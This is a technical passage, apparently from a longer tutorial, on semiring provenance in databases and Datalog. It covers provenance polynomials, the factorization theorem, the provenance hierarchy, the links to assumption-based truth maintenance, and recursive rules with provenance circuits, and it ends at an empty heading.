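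AI researchers had already used semirings in constraint satisfaction, where a program looks for values that meet a set of conditions as well as possible. These researchers assumed that addition is idempotent, which is reasonable for finding the best solution but rules out counting derivations. Green and his coauthors learned of this research from a colleague and a referee. They wrote that the two fields "sadly tend to ignore each other", and gave their own first submission as evidence.

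### Provenance polynomials

One can give each base fact its own token and calculate with the tokens as symbols, instead of choosing a particular kind of annotation. The results are polynomials whose variables are tokens and whose coefficients are natural numbers. Green and colleagues propose N[X], the set of all such polynomials over the set of tokens X, as the general form of provenance.

In the 2007 paper's example, the tuple (d, e) gets the polynomial 2r² + rs, where r and s label base facts. Each term represents a combination of base facts. Its coefficient is the number of derivations that use that combination, and the exponent on a fact is the number of times each of those derivations uses it. So (d, e) has two derivations that each use r twice, and a third that uses r and s once each.

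Another answer to the same query, (f, e), has the polynomial 2s² + rs. Its lineage is {r, s}, the same as that of (d, e), but the two answers depend on different rows. Removing row r eliminates every term of 2r² + rs, the polynomial for (d, e), but leaves 2s² in the polynomial for (f, e). With five copies of r and one of s, the first polynomial gives 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55 copies of (d, e), and the second gives 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 7 copies of (f, e).

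The town's exposure has the polynomial (L1 + L2)M, which multiplies out to L1M + L2M. The other conclusions with the same flat list have different polynomials: L1L2M if the office requires both reports, L1 + L2 + M if any one fact is enough, and L1L2 + L1M if report 1 is required along with either of the other two facts.

A polynomial still doesn't name the intermediate facts or the rules used in a derivation, so L1M doesn't show that the program first concluded that the well was contaminated. It also doesn't record the order in which the query combined the facts, because multiplication is commutative.

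### Computing once and evaluating many times

The main theorem of the paper says that polynomials contain enough information to recover any other semiring annotation. It relies on a special kind of function between semirings. A *homomorphism* h takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and preserves sums and products:

```
h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b)
h(a · b) = h(a) · h(b)
```

We can convert a database's annotations from one semiring to another before running a query, or run the query first and convert the annotations of the answers. Both orders give the same result if the conversion is a homomorphism, because each step of the query only adds and multiplies annotations. Green and colleagues prove that homomorphisms are the only conversions for which this works with every query.

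Replacing events by their probabilities, for example, is not a homomorphism. If row r is present with probability 0.5, then the event "r and r" also has probability 0.5, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25. Probabilistic databases therefore carry events through the query and calculate exact probabilities afterwards.

To convert a polynomial to an annotation in any commutative semiring K, one replaces each token with a value from K and evaluates the result with the + and · of K. This substitution is the only homomorphism from N[X] to K that gives the tokens those values. The *factorization theorem* follows, so one can find the annotations a query would produce in K by running the query once with tokens, keeping the polynomials, and substituting the values later.

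The polynomial (L1 + L2)M can therefore answer many different questions without another run of the query:

| Question | + | · | L1 | L2 | M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion hold? | or | and | true | true | true | true |
| How many derivations does it have? | + | × | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What is its lineage? | union | union | {L1} | {L2} | {M} | {L1, L2, M} |
| What is its why-provenance? | union | pairwise union | {{L1}} | {{L2}} | {{M}} | {{L1, M}, {L2, M}} |
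| How good is the best derivation? | max | × | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | min | max | secret | public | confidential | confidential |
| What does the evidence cost? | min | + | $6 | $8 | $10 | $16 |

The *pairwise union* of two collections of sets contains every union of a set from the first with a set from the second. An assumption-based truth maintenance system uses the same step to update a label.

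The best-derivation score is max(0.9, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.72, which comes from the derivation that uses report 1. The weaker report doesn't affect it. If the sources were independent, the probability that at least one derivation is correct would be higher than 0.72. The conclusion requires only confidential clearance, because it can be derived from the public report and the confidential map. The derivation from the secret report and the map requires secret clearance. Tannen uses the same semirings to calculate scores, clearances and prices for the zoologists' notes about cats.

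The same numbers can mean different things in different semirings. In an example from Gatterbauer, two routes lead from point 1 to point 3 of a network. One uses links p and q, and the other uses r and s, so the polynomial is pq + rs. The links have the values p = 1, q = 1, r = 3 and s = 2. If these are lengths, the shortest route has length min(1 + 1, 3 + 2) = 2. If they are clearance levels, a traveller needs level min(max(1, 1), max(3, 2)) = 1.

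### Deleting a fact by setting its token to 0

Since 0 is the annotation of a row that isn't in the table, one can withdraw a base fact by setting its token to 0:

```
L1 = 0:   (0 + L2) · M  = L2 · M
M  = 0:   (L1 + L2) · 0 = 0
```

Without report 1, the town is still listed as exposed, but that conclusion now depends only on report 2 and the map. Without the map, the annotation is 0 and the town is no longer in the result. By the factorization theorem, the query would have produced these same annotations on a database without the withdrawn fact. An official can test the withdrawal of any combination of facts by setting their tokens to 0 in the stored polynomial.

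The method also updates scores and prices. If L1 is 0, the best-derivation score falls from 0.72 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the price semiring, addition is the minimum, so the semiring's 0 is infinity, the value that never changes a minimum. Withdrawing report 1 therefore requires an infinite price, since a price of $0 would make the report free. The cost of the evidence then rises from $16 to $18.

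A token can also be set to 1, which Tannen describes as the annotation for data that one doesn't track. If the office regards the map as beyond doubt, it can set M = 1, which reduces the polynomial to L1 + L2 and leaves only the dependence on the reports.

### How much each semiring loses

Polynomials can be long, and many applications don't need all the information in them. Green (2011), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations*, arranges the older forms of provenance in a hierarchy, with a homomorphism from each form to the less detailed ones below it. Tannen's version adds Sorp(X), the semiring of *absorptive* polynomials, in which a + ab = a. The table shows what his example and the polynomial for (d, e) become in these forms. Support sets are written as products, so xz stands for {x, z}.

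| Semiring | What it loses | 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz | 2r² + rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N[X], provenance polynomials | nothing | 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz | 2r² + rs |
| B[X], Boolean polynomials | coefficients | x²y + xy + y² + xz | r² + rs |
| Trio(X), from a database system for uncertain data | exponents | 3xy + 5y + xz | 2r + rs |
| Sorp(X), absorptive polynomials | coefficients, and every term that is a multiple of another | xy + y² + xz | r² + rs |
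| Why(X), why-provenance | coefficients and exponents | xy + y + xz | r + rs |
| PosBool(X), minimal support sets | coefficients, exponents, and every support set that contains another | y + xz | r |
| Lin(X), lineage | everything except the list of tokens | {x, y, z} | {r, s} |

The polynomial for the town's exposure has no exponents and no coefficients other than 1, so it keeps both its terms in every semiring except Lin(X).

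The order from most to least informative is only partial, because B[X] and Trio(X) each keep something that the other loses, as do minimal support sets and lineage. Cheney and colleagues show that one can't work out the lineage of an answer from its minimal support sets. For (d, e), the only minimal set is {r}, while the lineage also contains s. Nor can one work out the minimal sets from the lineage, because (d, e) and (f, e) have the same lineage but different minimal sets, {r} and {s}.

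How much provenance detail a system can discard depends on the questions it must answer later. Minimal support sets are enough to predict the effect of any withdrawal, but counting derivations also requires the coefficients. The Trio form 2r + rs gives the correct count of three when each row has one copy. With five copies of r and one of s, it gives 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 copies of (d, e) instead of 55, because it omits the exponent.

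A confidence score can depend on whether it is calculated from the polynomial or from the minimal support sets. If r has a confidence of 0.5 and s has 0.8, the polynomial 2r² + rs gives a best-derivation score of max(0.25, 0.4) = 0.4, while the minimal support set {r} gives 0.5. The polynomial's score is lower because the calculation multiplies the confidence in r by itself, as if a source that the query uses twice could fail two separate times. If the confidence measures whether row r is correct, 0.5 is the more sensible score, although the polynomial is the more detailed record. The semiring laws allow either calculation, so the choice depends on what the numbers mean.

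Dropping exponents makes x · x equal to x for a single token, but not for a sum. Gatterbauer points out that in Why(X) the square of x + y is x + xy + y, not x + y. One has to multiply out before dropping the exponents.

Where-provenance does not fit into the hierarchy. Cheney and colleagues prove this with a table that has columns A and B and a single row, (1, 1). One query returns the table unchanged, and another swaps the column names. Both return the row (1, 1), with the same annotation in any semiring. But the value in column A comes from the original column A under the first query and from the original column B under the second. A semiring annotation applies to a whole row, so it can't show where each value came from.

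### The 2007 definition of lineage

Why-provenance, as the term is now usually used, keeps each support set separate, so it distinguishes (d, e), which has {r} and {r, s}, from (f, e), which has {s} and {r, s}. The 2007 paper uses "why-provenance" for what researchers now usually call lineage, which can't distinguish the two answers, so a reader could wrongly conclude that why-provenance can't either.

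The paper's semiring for lineage also contains an error. It uses set union for both + and ·, and the empty set for both 0 and 1, although the paper's definition of selection requires 0 and 1 to differ. The law a · 0 = 0 then fails, because the union of {L1} with the empty set is {L1}. For example, Report 1 has the annotation {L1}, and a nonexistent map entry has the empty set. The join rule, applied literally, multiplies these to get {L1} instead of 0, so the result would wrongly include every town that the well does not supply.

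This problem never arises in real databases, because they only join rows that exist, but the algebra still had to be corrected. Green's later paper adds an element, ⊥, to annotate absent rows. Adding ⊥ to a set leaves the set unchanged, and multiplying any set by ⊥ gives ⊥. The empty set remains the 1 of the semiring, and annotates a row that is present but has no tracked source. Cheney and colleagues trace the corrected semirings to discussions among themselves, Green, Tannen and another researcher.

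### Equivalent queries with different annotations

The framework guarantees equal annotations only for queries that one can turn into each other with the semiring laws. Two queries may return the same rows from every ordinary database and still fail this test, if their equivalence relies on idempotent unions or self-joins. An example is the careless contamination rule from the discussion of why-provenance, which repeats the condition that a report found solvent in the well:

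| Annotation of Contaminated(well) | Original rule | Careless rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | L1 + L2 | L1² + 2·L1·L2 + L2² |
| Number of derivations | 2 | 4 |
| Best-derivation score | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Why-provenance | {L1}, {L2} | {L1}, {L2}, {L1, L2} |
| Minimal support sets | {L1}, {L2} | {L1}, {L2} |
| Lineage | {L1, L2} | {L1, L2} |

Adding a redundant condition lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.81, even though the evidence and the conclusion are the same. Lineage is unchanged here, but a redundant condition can change it in other queries. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a query copies each row (x, y) of a table, with the redundant condition that some row starts with x. The table has rows t = (1, 2) and t′ = (1, 3). The condition changes the annotation on the copy of t from t to t² + t · t′, so the copy's lineage now includes t′, which has no bearing on whether (1, 2)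 belongs in the result.

These differences are correct for someone who wants to know how a program reached its answer, since the two programs did different work. They are a problem if an optimiser introduces them without the user's knowledge. Green limits this risk by showing that two queries built from the positive operations give the same polynomials on every database exactly when they return each row the same number of times on every database. SQL keeps duplicates by default, so an optimiser usually has to preserve their number, and so preserves the polynomials too. When a query asks for distinct rows, the optimiser can remove a redundant join, which would change the polynomials.

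Very few rewritings pass this test. Green shows that two such queries have the same polynomials only if, when written out as lists of rules, they are identical except for variable names and the order of rules and conditions.

Minimal support sets are the better record for someone who wants to know what evidence supports a conclusion, regardless of how the query is written, because they are the same for equivalent queries. This is also true of any other annotations that satisfy a + a = a, a · a = a and a + a · b = a. Security clearances satisfy these laws, so the careless rule doesn't change who may read the conclusion that the well is contaminated.

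## How provenance annotations correspond to truth-maintenance labels

The minimal support sets of a database answer closely resemble the labels in de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, and the two are identical when the rules contain no "not" and the data contain no contradictions. This equivalence holds for one semiring and one kind of rule, and there is little evidence that semiring provenance developed from truth maintenance.

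### From annotation to label

PosBool(X) is the semiring of expressions that combine tokens with "and" and "or". Two expressions count as equal if they are true under the same assignments of true or false to the tokens, so (L1 or L2) and M is the same element as (L1 and M) or (L2 and M).

Each element can be written in exactly one way as an "or of ands" in which no term contains another. A set of tokens satisfies an expression if the expression is true when those tokens are true and all others are false. Because the expression has no "not", adding tokens to a satisfying set never makes the expression false. The satisfying sets are therefore the minimal ones and all the larger sets that contain them. Turning each minimal set into an "and" and joining these with "or" gives an expression equivalent to the original. Any other equivalent "or of ands" without redundant terms would have the same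 minimal sets, and so the same terms.

Suppose a program has only *definite* rules, which have a single conclusion and no "not". A set of base facts derives a conclusion exactly when some derivation tree has all its leaves in the set. Each tree adds an "and" of its leaves to the annotation, and this "and" is true exactly when the set contains all of them. So a set derives the conclusion exactly when it makes the annotation true, and the smallest such sets are the terms of the minimal form. If no contradictions are possible, these sets are also the environments in the label.

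The calculations match too. Green describes PosBool(X) as collections of sets in which no set contains another, and credits Tannen with this description. Addition puts two collections together, multiplication takes their pairwise unions, and after either operation one drops every set that contains another. De Kleer's label update starts the same way. The two labels from his worked example combine like this:

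```
(AB + BCD)(AC + DE) = ABC + ABDE + ABCD + BCDE
                    = ABC + ABDE + BCDE
```

De Kleer's system also drops ABDE, because {A, B, E} is a nogood. The algebra has no such step.

In the 2007 paper, the answer (d, e) has the polynomial 2r² + rs. Its lineage is {r, s}, its why-provenance consists of the sets {r} and {r, s}, and its label contains only {r}. Someone reading only the lineage would think the answer depends on s, when r alone is enough to derive it. The label omits s, so it doesn't show that the query also used s.

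AI researchers reached the same form through logic, where its terms are called *prime implicants*. Reiter and de Kleer proved that {L1, M} is in the label of Exposed(town) exactly when the justifications imply "not L1, or not M, or Exposed(town)" and imply no shorter part of that statement. Their theorem also covers contradictions. If L1 and M were incompatible, the justifications would imply the shorter statement "not L1, or not M", so {L1, M} would not be in the label.

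*Argument Calculus and Networks* (Darwiche, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s that went online much later, gives an example in which every sentence, including each rule, has a token. It is raining (a1), the sprinkler is on (a2), rain makes the grass wet (a3), the sprinkler makes the grass wet (a4), and somebody has recorded that the grass is wet (a5). The weakest condition on the tokens that guarantees wet grass is (a1 and a3) or (a2 and a4) or a5. Darwiche calls this condition the *argument* for the sentence "the grass is wet" and proves that the argument's prime implicants are the sentence's label.

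Without the restriction to definite rules, the correspondence can fail. Suppose we learn from report D that one of two wells is contaminated, but not which, and from maps M1 and M2 that both supply the town. The town is exposed either way, and {D, M1, M2} is a minimal support set in Reiter and de Kleer's generalised system. But the semiring calculation gives 0, because neither well is known to be contaminated and so no derivation tree leads to the conclusion. Darwiche proves more generally that one can't always find the argument for an "or" statement from the arguments for its two parts.

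The match also requires the problem solver to have sent every rule application to the truth-maintenance system. Otherwise the label may have fewer support sets than the annotation.

### What the label leaves out

The label {r} is enough to predict how any withdrawal affects (d, e). It omits three facts that are in 2r² + rs and that an auditor sometimes needs: two derivations use r alone, each of those uses r twice, and a third derivation uses r with s.

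The number of derivations matters when someone has to reconcile a total. If (d, e) is a payment and the database keeps duplicates, the query lists the payment three times, but evaluating the label with one copy of r gives a count of one.

The number of times a derivation uses a row matters when each use costs money. Suppose the owner of the table charges $6 for each lookup of r and $2 for each lookup of s. A derivation that looks up r twice costs $12, and the one that looks up each row once costs $8. An auditor who has only the label would expect a bill of $6, but no derivation costs that amount.

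The redundant alternative, rs, matters when someone needs to know what the program read. Suppose the health office has a second rule that infers contamination from a positive report together with a patient's medical record, H. With one report, L1, the annotation of Contaminated(well) is L1 + L1·H and the label is {L1}. The label omits H because the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but someone checking whether the office was allowed to read the medical record needs to know that the program did.

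The label also doesn't help if the office later repeals the first rule. The conclusion would then depend on L1·H, which the label dropped as redundant because the rules had no tokens of their own. De Kleer advises giving tokens to rules that may be retracted. If the office had done this, using R1 and R2, the annotation would be R1·L1 + R2·L1·H, and the label would keep both terms because neither contains the other.

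### The other parts

Green and colleagues also describe the annotations of a Datalog program by a set of equations, one for each derived fact. If C stands for Contaminated(well) and E for Exposed(town), these are

```
C = L1 + L2
E = C · M
```

Each term on the right is one rule application. L1 corresponds to the justification J1, L2 to J2 and C · M to J3, so a network of justifications without out-lists is a set of such equations. Solving them over true and false gives Doyle's IN and OUT, and solving them in PosBool(X) gives de Kleer's labels. When the equations are circular, Green and colleagues take the smallest solution. If the only support for each of two wells being contaminated is that the other is, both conclusions therefore get false. Doyle gets the same result by requiring well-founded support.

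| Truth maintenance | Semiring provenance |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Base fact with its own token |
| Premise that nobody will question | Base fact whose token is 1 |
| Justification | One rule application in the derivation graph |
| Environment | Support set |
| Label | Annotation in PosBool(X), in minimal form |
| Label that contains only the empty set | 1 |
| Empty label | 0 |
| Change of context | Change of token values |
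| Nogood | None |
| Out-list | None |
| Guidance of the problem solver's search | None |

The label and the annotation both leave out the steps between the base facts and the conclusion, which the network records. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) keeps these steps by defining a derivation as nested rules. Its derivations don't obey the semiring laws, because semiring multiplication must be associative and regrouping nested rules gives a different derivation.

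A *context* in de Kleer's system is everything that follows from a chosen set of assumptions. Almeida and Casals list rapid switching between contexts, and the what-if analysis it allows, among the system's main advantages. In the semiring framework, switching contexts corresponds to setting the chosen tokens to true and the others to false. Tokens can also take other values, such as prices.

Truth maintenance researchers had started to combine labels with numbers around 1990. Two papers from that period have online copies dated 2013. *Possibilistic Assumption based Truth Maintenance System* attaches a degree of certainty to each environment, so that the system can find the hypotheses that support a conclusion most strongly. *A Logical Interpretation of Dempster-Shafer Theory* treats the label as a Boolean summary of the proofs and calculates degrees of belief from it. Each paper extends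 the label for one theory of uncertainty, whereas the factorization theorem of 2007 covers every commutative semiring.

Fault diagnosis has a similar structure. In Darwiche's example, a circuit has three gates, and for certain inputs its output should be on if gate Z works and at least one of X and Y works. This condition, (X or Y) and Z, has the same form as (L1 + L2)M. If the output is off, then either Z is faulty or both X and Y are. Likewise, to remove the conclusion that the town is exposed, an official would have to delete either the map (M) or both reports (L1 and L2).

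Results about computation time also carry over. Provan (1988) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* that checking whether any minimal supports exist is quick, but that for almost all Boolean expressions the time to list them grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. Suppose a regional alert requires 20 particular wells to be contaminated, and each well has two positive reports. The label has 2²⁰ environments, a little over a million. The annotation (L1 + L2)(L3 + L4)... has only 40 tokens in factored form. A database can store it in that form, while de Kleer's system stores the full list. Reiter and de Kleer also considered a system that keeps only what the reasoner has sent and works out the supports on request. They recommended it for reasoners that add statements often and query rarely.

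### Contradictions, defaults and search

Provenance annotations can identify a nogood, but they don't remove the conclusions that depend on it. In the earlier example, map M shows the well supplying the town, and map N shows it supplying a village instead. The health office could write a rule that derives a fact called Conflict whenever one well supplies two places. The minimal support set of Conflict is {M, N}, which is the nogood. But the database treats Conflict as an ordinary fact, so the joint alert for both places keeps the annotation L1·M·N + L2·M·N, and the office would still send it out.

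One can remove nogoods by adding the law M · N = 0 to PosBool(X). Every term that contains both maps then disappears, and the result is still a commutative semiring. This is a stronger change than setting tokens to true or false, because it makes the product 0 without making M or N 0. The law can be added only after somebody has decided which facts are contradictions and found their support sets. De Kleer's system removes nogoods while the problem solver is still working.

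Neither system can determine which map is wrong. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), an updated version of a 1992 paper, adds a ranking of the premises by reliability and rejects the least reliable premise behind each contradiction. This can restore a premise that was rejected earlier. Suppose a weak source says that the north well is clean, a better one says that neither the north nor the south well is clean, and the best one says that the south well is clean. The first claim is rejected because it contradicts the second. Once the third claim rules out the second, nothing contradicts the first, so it is accepted again.

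Out-lists correspond less closely to the algebra because withdrawing a belief can bring a conclusion IN, as with TapWaterAllowed(town), while sums and products of tokens can't go from false to true when a token goes from true to false. Later assumption-based systems accept some negation. *Compositional Model Repositories* describes an extended version (2011) whose justifications may include negated statements. Negated statements still differ from an out-list, which requires only that the system lack a reason to believe something.

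De Kleer's system also affects what the problem solver does next. In the puzzle about x, y and z, once the program has recorded that y = 0 and z = 0 conflict, it infers that z is 1 whenever y is 0, and doesn't try z = 0 again with y = 0 when it changes x. A Datalog engine, by contrast, applies every rule it can, whatever the annotations are.

The 2007 paper comes closest to this in its algorithm for recursive rules, which can ignore later derivations of a fact it has already derived. The paper counts a derivation as new only if its support is smaller than any found so far for the same fact. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because it would also discard a later derivation from completely different evidence. The algorithm needs the test in de Kleer's update, which discards a new set only if it contains an old one. Even then, the test only saves work on extra derivations and doesn't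 affect which facts the engine looks for.

### Descent or rediscovery

The 2007 paper does not present its annotations as a development of truth maintenance. Its related-work section covers lineage, incomplete and probabilistic databases, Datalog with duplicates, formal languages and constraint satisfaction, and none of its 33 references is about truth maintenance. PosBool(X) originated separately in database research, in the conditional tables that Imielinski and Lipski published in 1984, two years before de Kleer's paper.

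A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that anyone who looks for the smallest sets of facts behind a conclusion is likely to arrive at the same form. Reiter and de Kleer took prime implicants from the design of switching circuits, where engineers use them to minimize the number of gates. Green identifies the semiring of minimal support sets with the free distributive lattice, a standard object in algebra. Both prime implicants and this lattice describe expressions made of "and" and "or".

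Truth maintenance also had an algebraic theory by 1987, when Brown, Gaucas and Benanav used one in *An Algebraic Foundation for Truth Maintenance* to compare different styles of truth maintenance and expose their computational difficulties. In 1998, Goodman used "derivation semirings" to represent the set of derivations of an item, which *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* describes as similar to provenance semirings. The 2007 provenance semirings paper cites neither work.

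Darwiche's result equates the label with the prime implicants of an argument, and Green's equates minimal support sets with PosBool(X). Together, these results show that truth-maintenance labels correspond to PosBool(X) annotations for definite rules without contradictions. The two papers had different aims, and it is unclear who first combined their results in print.

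## Recursive rules and infinitely many derivations

Suppose the health office adds a rule for water that flows from one well to another:

```
Contaminated(w) :- Contaminated(v), Pipe(v, w)
```

The rule is recursive because Contaminated appears in both its head and its body. Both laboratory reports, L1 and L2, are about the north well. One pipe (token P) runs from the north well to the south well, and another (token Q) runs back.

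Contaminated(north) follows from report 1 alone. It also follows from Contaminated(south), which follows from Contaminated(north), which follows from report 1. This second derivation has a taller tree with the leaves L1, P and Q. Repeating the cycle gives a tree that uses P and Q twice, and each further repetition gives a new tree, so there are infinitely many derivations.

The evaluation loop finds the north well in its first round, the south well in its second and nothing new in its third, so it stops. But the annotation is a sum over infinitely many derivation trees.

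### One equation per derived fact

Green and colleagues solved this in 2007 with the equations that also describe a network of justifications, one for each derived fact. If N and S are the annotations of the north and south wells, then

```
N = L1 + L2 + S · Q
S = N · P
```

To solve them, start with 0 for both, put these values into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results:

| Round | N | S |
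|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 + L2 | 0 |
| 2 | L1 + L2 | (L1 + L2)P |
| 3 | (L1 + L2)(1 + PQ) | (L1 + L2)P |
| 4 | (L1 + L2)(1 + PQ) | (L1 + L2)P(1 + PQ) |

Each round adds the derivation trees that are one level taller. The values never decrease, and the solution is the smallest value that is at least as large as all of them. Green and colleagues prove that this solution, the *least fixed point*, equals the sum over all derivation trees.

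Substituting the second equation into the first gives N = L1 + L2 + PQ · N, which has the form x = b + ax. The solution is a\*b, where a\* stands for 1 + a + a² + a³ + …. If the annotations are true and false, a\* is always true. If they are counts and a is 1, a\* is infinite.

The method needs a semiring in which such infinite sums exist. In a semiring, a ≤ b means that adding some element to a gives b. The semiring is *ω-continuous* if this relation is a partial order, every sequence a₀ ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ ... has a least upper bound, and addition and multiplication preserve these bounds. The natural numbers are not ω-continuous, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... has no upper bound among them, but they become so when ∞ is added as an extra element.

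Provenance polynomials fail too, since a polynomial has only finitely many terms. Green and colleagues replace them with *formal power series*, which can have infinitely many. "Formal" means that the series is treated as a list of terms with coefficients, whether or not it has a sum. The factorization theorem still holds, so one can compute the series once and then evaluate it in any commutative ω-continuous semiring.

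A coefficient may also be ∞. Suppose one rule derives A from B, another derives B from A, and A is also a base fact with the token x. Each pass around this cycle gives a new tree for A without using another base fact, so A's annotation is ∞x. Green and colleagues trace infinite coefficients to such cycles, in which the body of each rule is a single derived fact. Any fact derived from one on the cycle also gets infinite coefficients, although their theorem is stated only for facts on the cycle.

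The 2007 paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether a fact has finitely many derivation trees and, if so, returns its polynomial. For facts with infinitely many trees, a second algorithm computes the coefficient of any single term in the series. The official could therefore find out how many derivations use report 1 and go round the pipes twice, without computing the whole series.

### A pipe that leads back to its own station

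The coefficients become more interesting when a rule joins two derived facts. These two rules find every pair of places between which water can flow:

```
Flows(x, y) :- Pipe(x, y)
Flows(x, y) :- Flows(x, z), Flows(z, y)
```

Suppose a pumping station has a single pipe, which returns the water to the same station. Let s be the token of that pipe and v the annotation of Flows(station, station). The first rule contributes s and the second contributes v · v, so

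```
v = s + v²
```

Starting from 0, the rounds give

```
round 1:  s
round 2:  s + s²
round 3:  s + s² + 2s³ + s⁴
round 4:  s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 6s⁵ + 6s⁶ + 4s⁷ + s⁸
```

After round n, the coefficients up to sⁿ no longer change. The solution begins

```
v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + ...
```

The coefficient of sⁿ is the number of derivation trees with n leaves. Three laps of the pipe have two trees, because the second rule can split the journey after the first lap or the second. Four laps have five trees, because the rule can split the journey after the first lap (2 trees), the second (1 tree) or the third (2 trees). In general, the coefficient of sⁿ⁺¹ is (2n)! / (n!(n + 1)!). These coefficients are the Catalan numbers, which also count the ways to put brackets in a product.

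None of these numbers measures how much evidence there is. All the trees rest on one row of the table. The coefficients also depend on how the programmer wrote the rules. If the second rule were

```
Flows(x, y) :- Flows(x, z), Pipe(z, y)
```

the equation would be v = s + v · s, with the solution s + s² + s³ + ..., in which every coefficient is 1. Both programs derive the same facts from the same pipes.

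### Absorption

In an absorptive semiring a + ab = a, or equivalently 1 + a = 1. The second round for v then gives s + s² = s, the same as the first, and the calculation stops with v = s. The two wells get

```
N = L1 + L2
S = L1 · P + L2 · P
```

These are the labels that de Kleer's system finds for wells that imply each other's contamination.

The same thing happens with every Datalog program. Fan, Koutris and Roy give a short proof in *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025). If a fact appears twice on one path from the root of a derivation tree to a leaf, replacing the subtree at the upper occurrence with the subtree at the lower one gives another derivation of the same conclusion. The new tree uses a subset of the original leaves, so its product absorbs the original tree's product. Repeating this leaves only trees in which no fact appears below itself, and a finite database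 has only finitely many of those.

Clearances, minimal support sets and best-derivation scores between 0 and 1 are all absorptive. Prices are also absorptive if none is negative, so another trip around the loop of pipes never makes the evidence cheaper. If each trip earned a $1 rebate, the price could fall without limit.

### Provenance circuits

A finite annotation can still be very large. Suppose a contaminated well, with the token L, feeds 20 stages of pumping stations, with two stations in each stage. The well has a separate pipe to each station in the first stage, and every station has a separate pipe to each station in the next. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 routes to each station in the last stage, and each route is a separate support set with 21 members, the well and 20 pipes.

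The recursive rule computes each station's annotation from the annotations in the previous stage, so it doesn't have to go through the routes one by one. If A and B are the annotations of the two stations in one stage, and p and q are the pipes that lead from them to a station in the next, that station has the annotation A · p + B · q. This takes two multiplications and one addition, however many routes lead to the first two stations. The first stage takes two multiplications and each of the other 19 takes six operations, three for each station, so the whole network takes 116 operations.

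A *provenance circuit* stores the annotation in this form. It is a graph with tokens at the bottom and a sum or product at every other node. Any number of nodes can use the same node's result, so the circuit stores A once even though both stations of the next stage use it. To test the effect of removing a pipe, one sets its token to false and repeats the 116 operations, without having to list the half a million support sets.

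In 2014, Deutch, Milo, Roy and Tannen proved that every fact derived by a Datalog program has such a circuit in any absorptive semiring, of size at most polynomial in the size of the database. The circuit can be built with one layer for each round of the calculation, where each layer has one copy of every equation and takes its inputs from the layer before. If the program derives k facts, k layers are enough, because any taller derivation tree repeats a fact on some path and is absorbed by a smaller tree.

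The circuit makes an annotation easy to evaluate, but reading off all the support sets still requires multiplying everything out.

### Which trees should count

Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*, question whether the sum should include every tree in the first place. A Datalog program derives finitely many facts, so they find it unnatural that one of them should have infinite multiplicity. They compare the 2007 definition with several others:

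- *Minimal-depth trees*: only the shortest trees count. This corresponds to stopping the evaluation as soon as the fact appears. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, use such trees to debug programs in the Soufflé engine.
- *Hereditary minimal-depth trees*: every part of the tree must also be the shortest derivation of its own root. This corresponds to an evaluation that derives each fact only once.
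- *Non-recursive trees*: a tree counts if no fact in it appears below itself.
- *Model-based definitions*: these don't use trees. They treat each rule as a requirement that the annotation of its head be large enough for the annotations of its body, and keep only what all permitted assignments of annotations have in common.

The tree-based definitions can disagree even without recursion. Bourgaux and colleagues give an example with four base facts, which fits the water case if the office issues a warning whenever a well is contaminated and the map shows that it supplies a town. The facts are an inspector's record that the well is contaminated (c), the map showing the supply (d), a record of a positive test (e), and a raw instrument reading (f). One rule derives a positive test from the reading, and another derives contamination from a positive test.

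| Trees counted | Annotation of the warning | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All, or all non-recursive | cd + de + df | The map is essential, and any one of the other three facts is enough |
| Minimal-depth | cd + de | The warning needs the inspector's record or the test record |
| Hereditary minimal-depth | cd | The warning needs the inspector's record |

Only the first conclusion is right. The minimal-depth trees leave out the raw reading because its derivation is one step longer. The last row also leaves out the test record, because the program can get "contaminated" from the inspector's record without applying a rule. If the inspector withdraws that record, setting c to 0 in the last annotation gives 0, and the office would cancel a warning it still has good evidence for. A short tree helps a programmer see how a fact was derived, but it can't be used to predict the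 effect of a withdrawal.

The model-based definitions agree with the top row in this case, but they can give different counts. Suppose separate rules derive contamination from a test and from an inspection, and the database holds two copies of each record. The 2007 definition gives four copies of the conclusion, while both model-based definitions in the paper give two. The first takes the larger count, and the second adds up only the distinct values, so it counts 2 once. With two copies of one record and three of the other, the first gives three and the second gives five. Some research on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field, was already using the larger count before anyone compared the definitions.

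For the facts A and B that derive each other, the 2007 definition gives ∞x, while the non-recursive and model-based definitions give x. Model-based annotations can still be infinite, though. If a rule derives A from A and B, and A and B are base facts with tokens x and y, both model-based definitions annotate A with x + xy + xy² + ..., while the non-recursive definition gives x.

Non-recursive trees are the only option that has all the properties the paper tests for, including correct behaviour when someone adds or deletes facts. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce circuits for them in the semiring of power series. This difficulty disappears in absorptive semirings, where the non-recursive definition, the 2007 definition and both model-based definitions give the same annotation. Someone who only needs to know what a conclusion depends on can use minimal support sets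 without choosing between these definitions, provided that the system hasn't already discarded the longer trees.

An ontology's general statements can be wrong as well as its facts, so *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) annotates both. Its definition of provenance agrees with the 2007 definition when the ontology amounts to a Datalog program and addition is idempotent. In Datalog, adding an extra base fact to the body of each rule has the same effect as annotating the rules.

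### Checking a claimed support set

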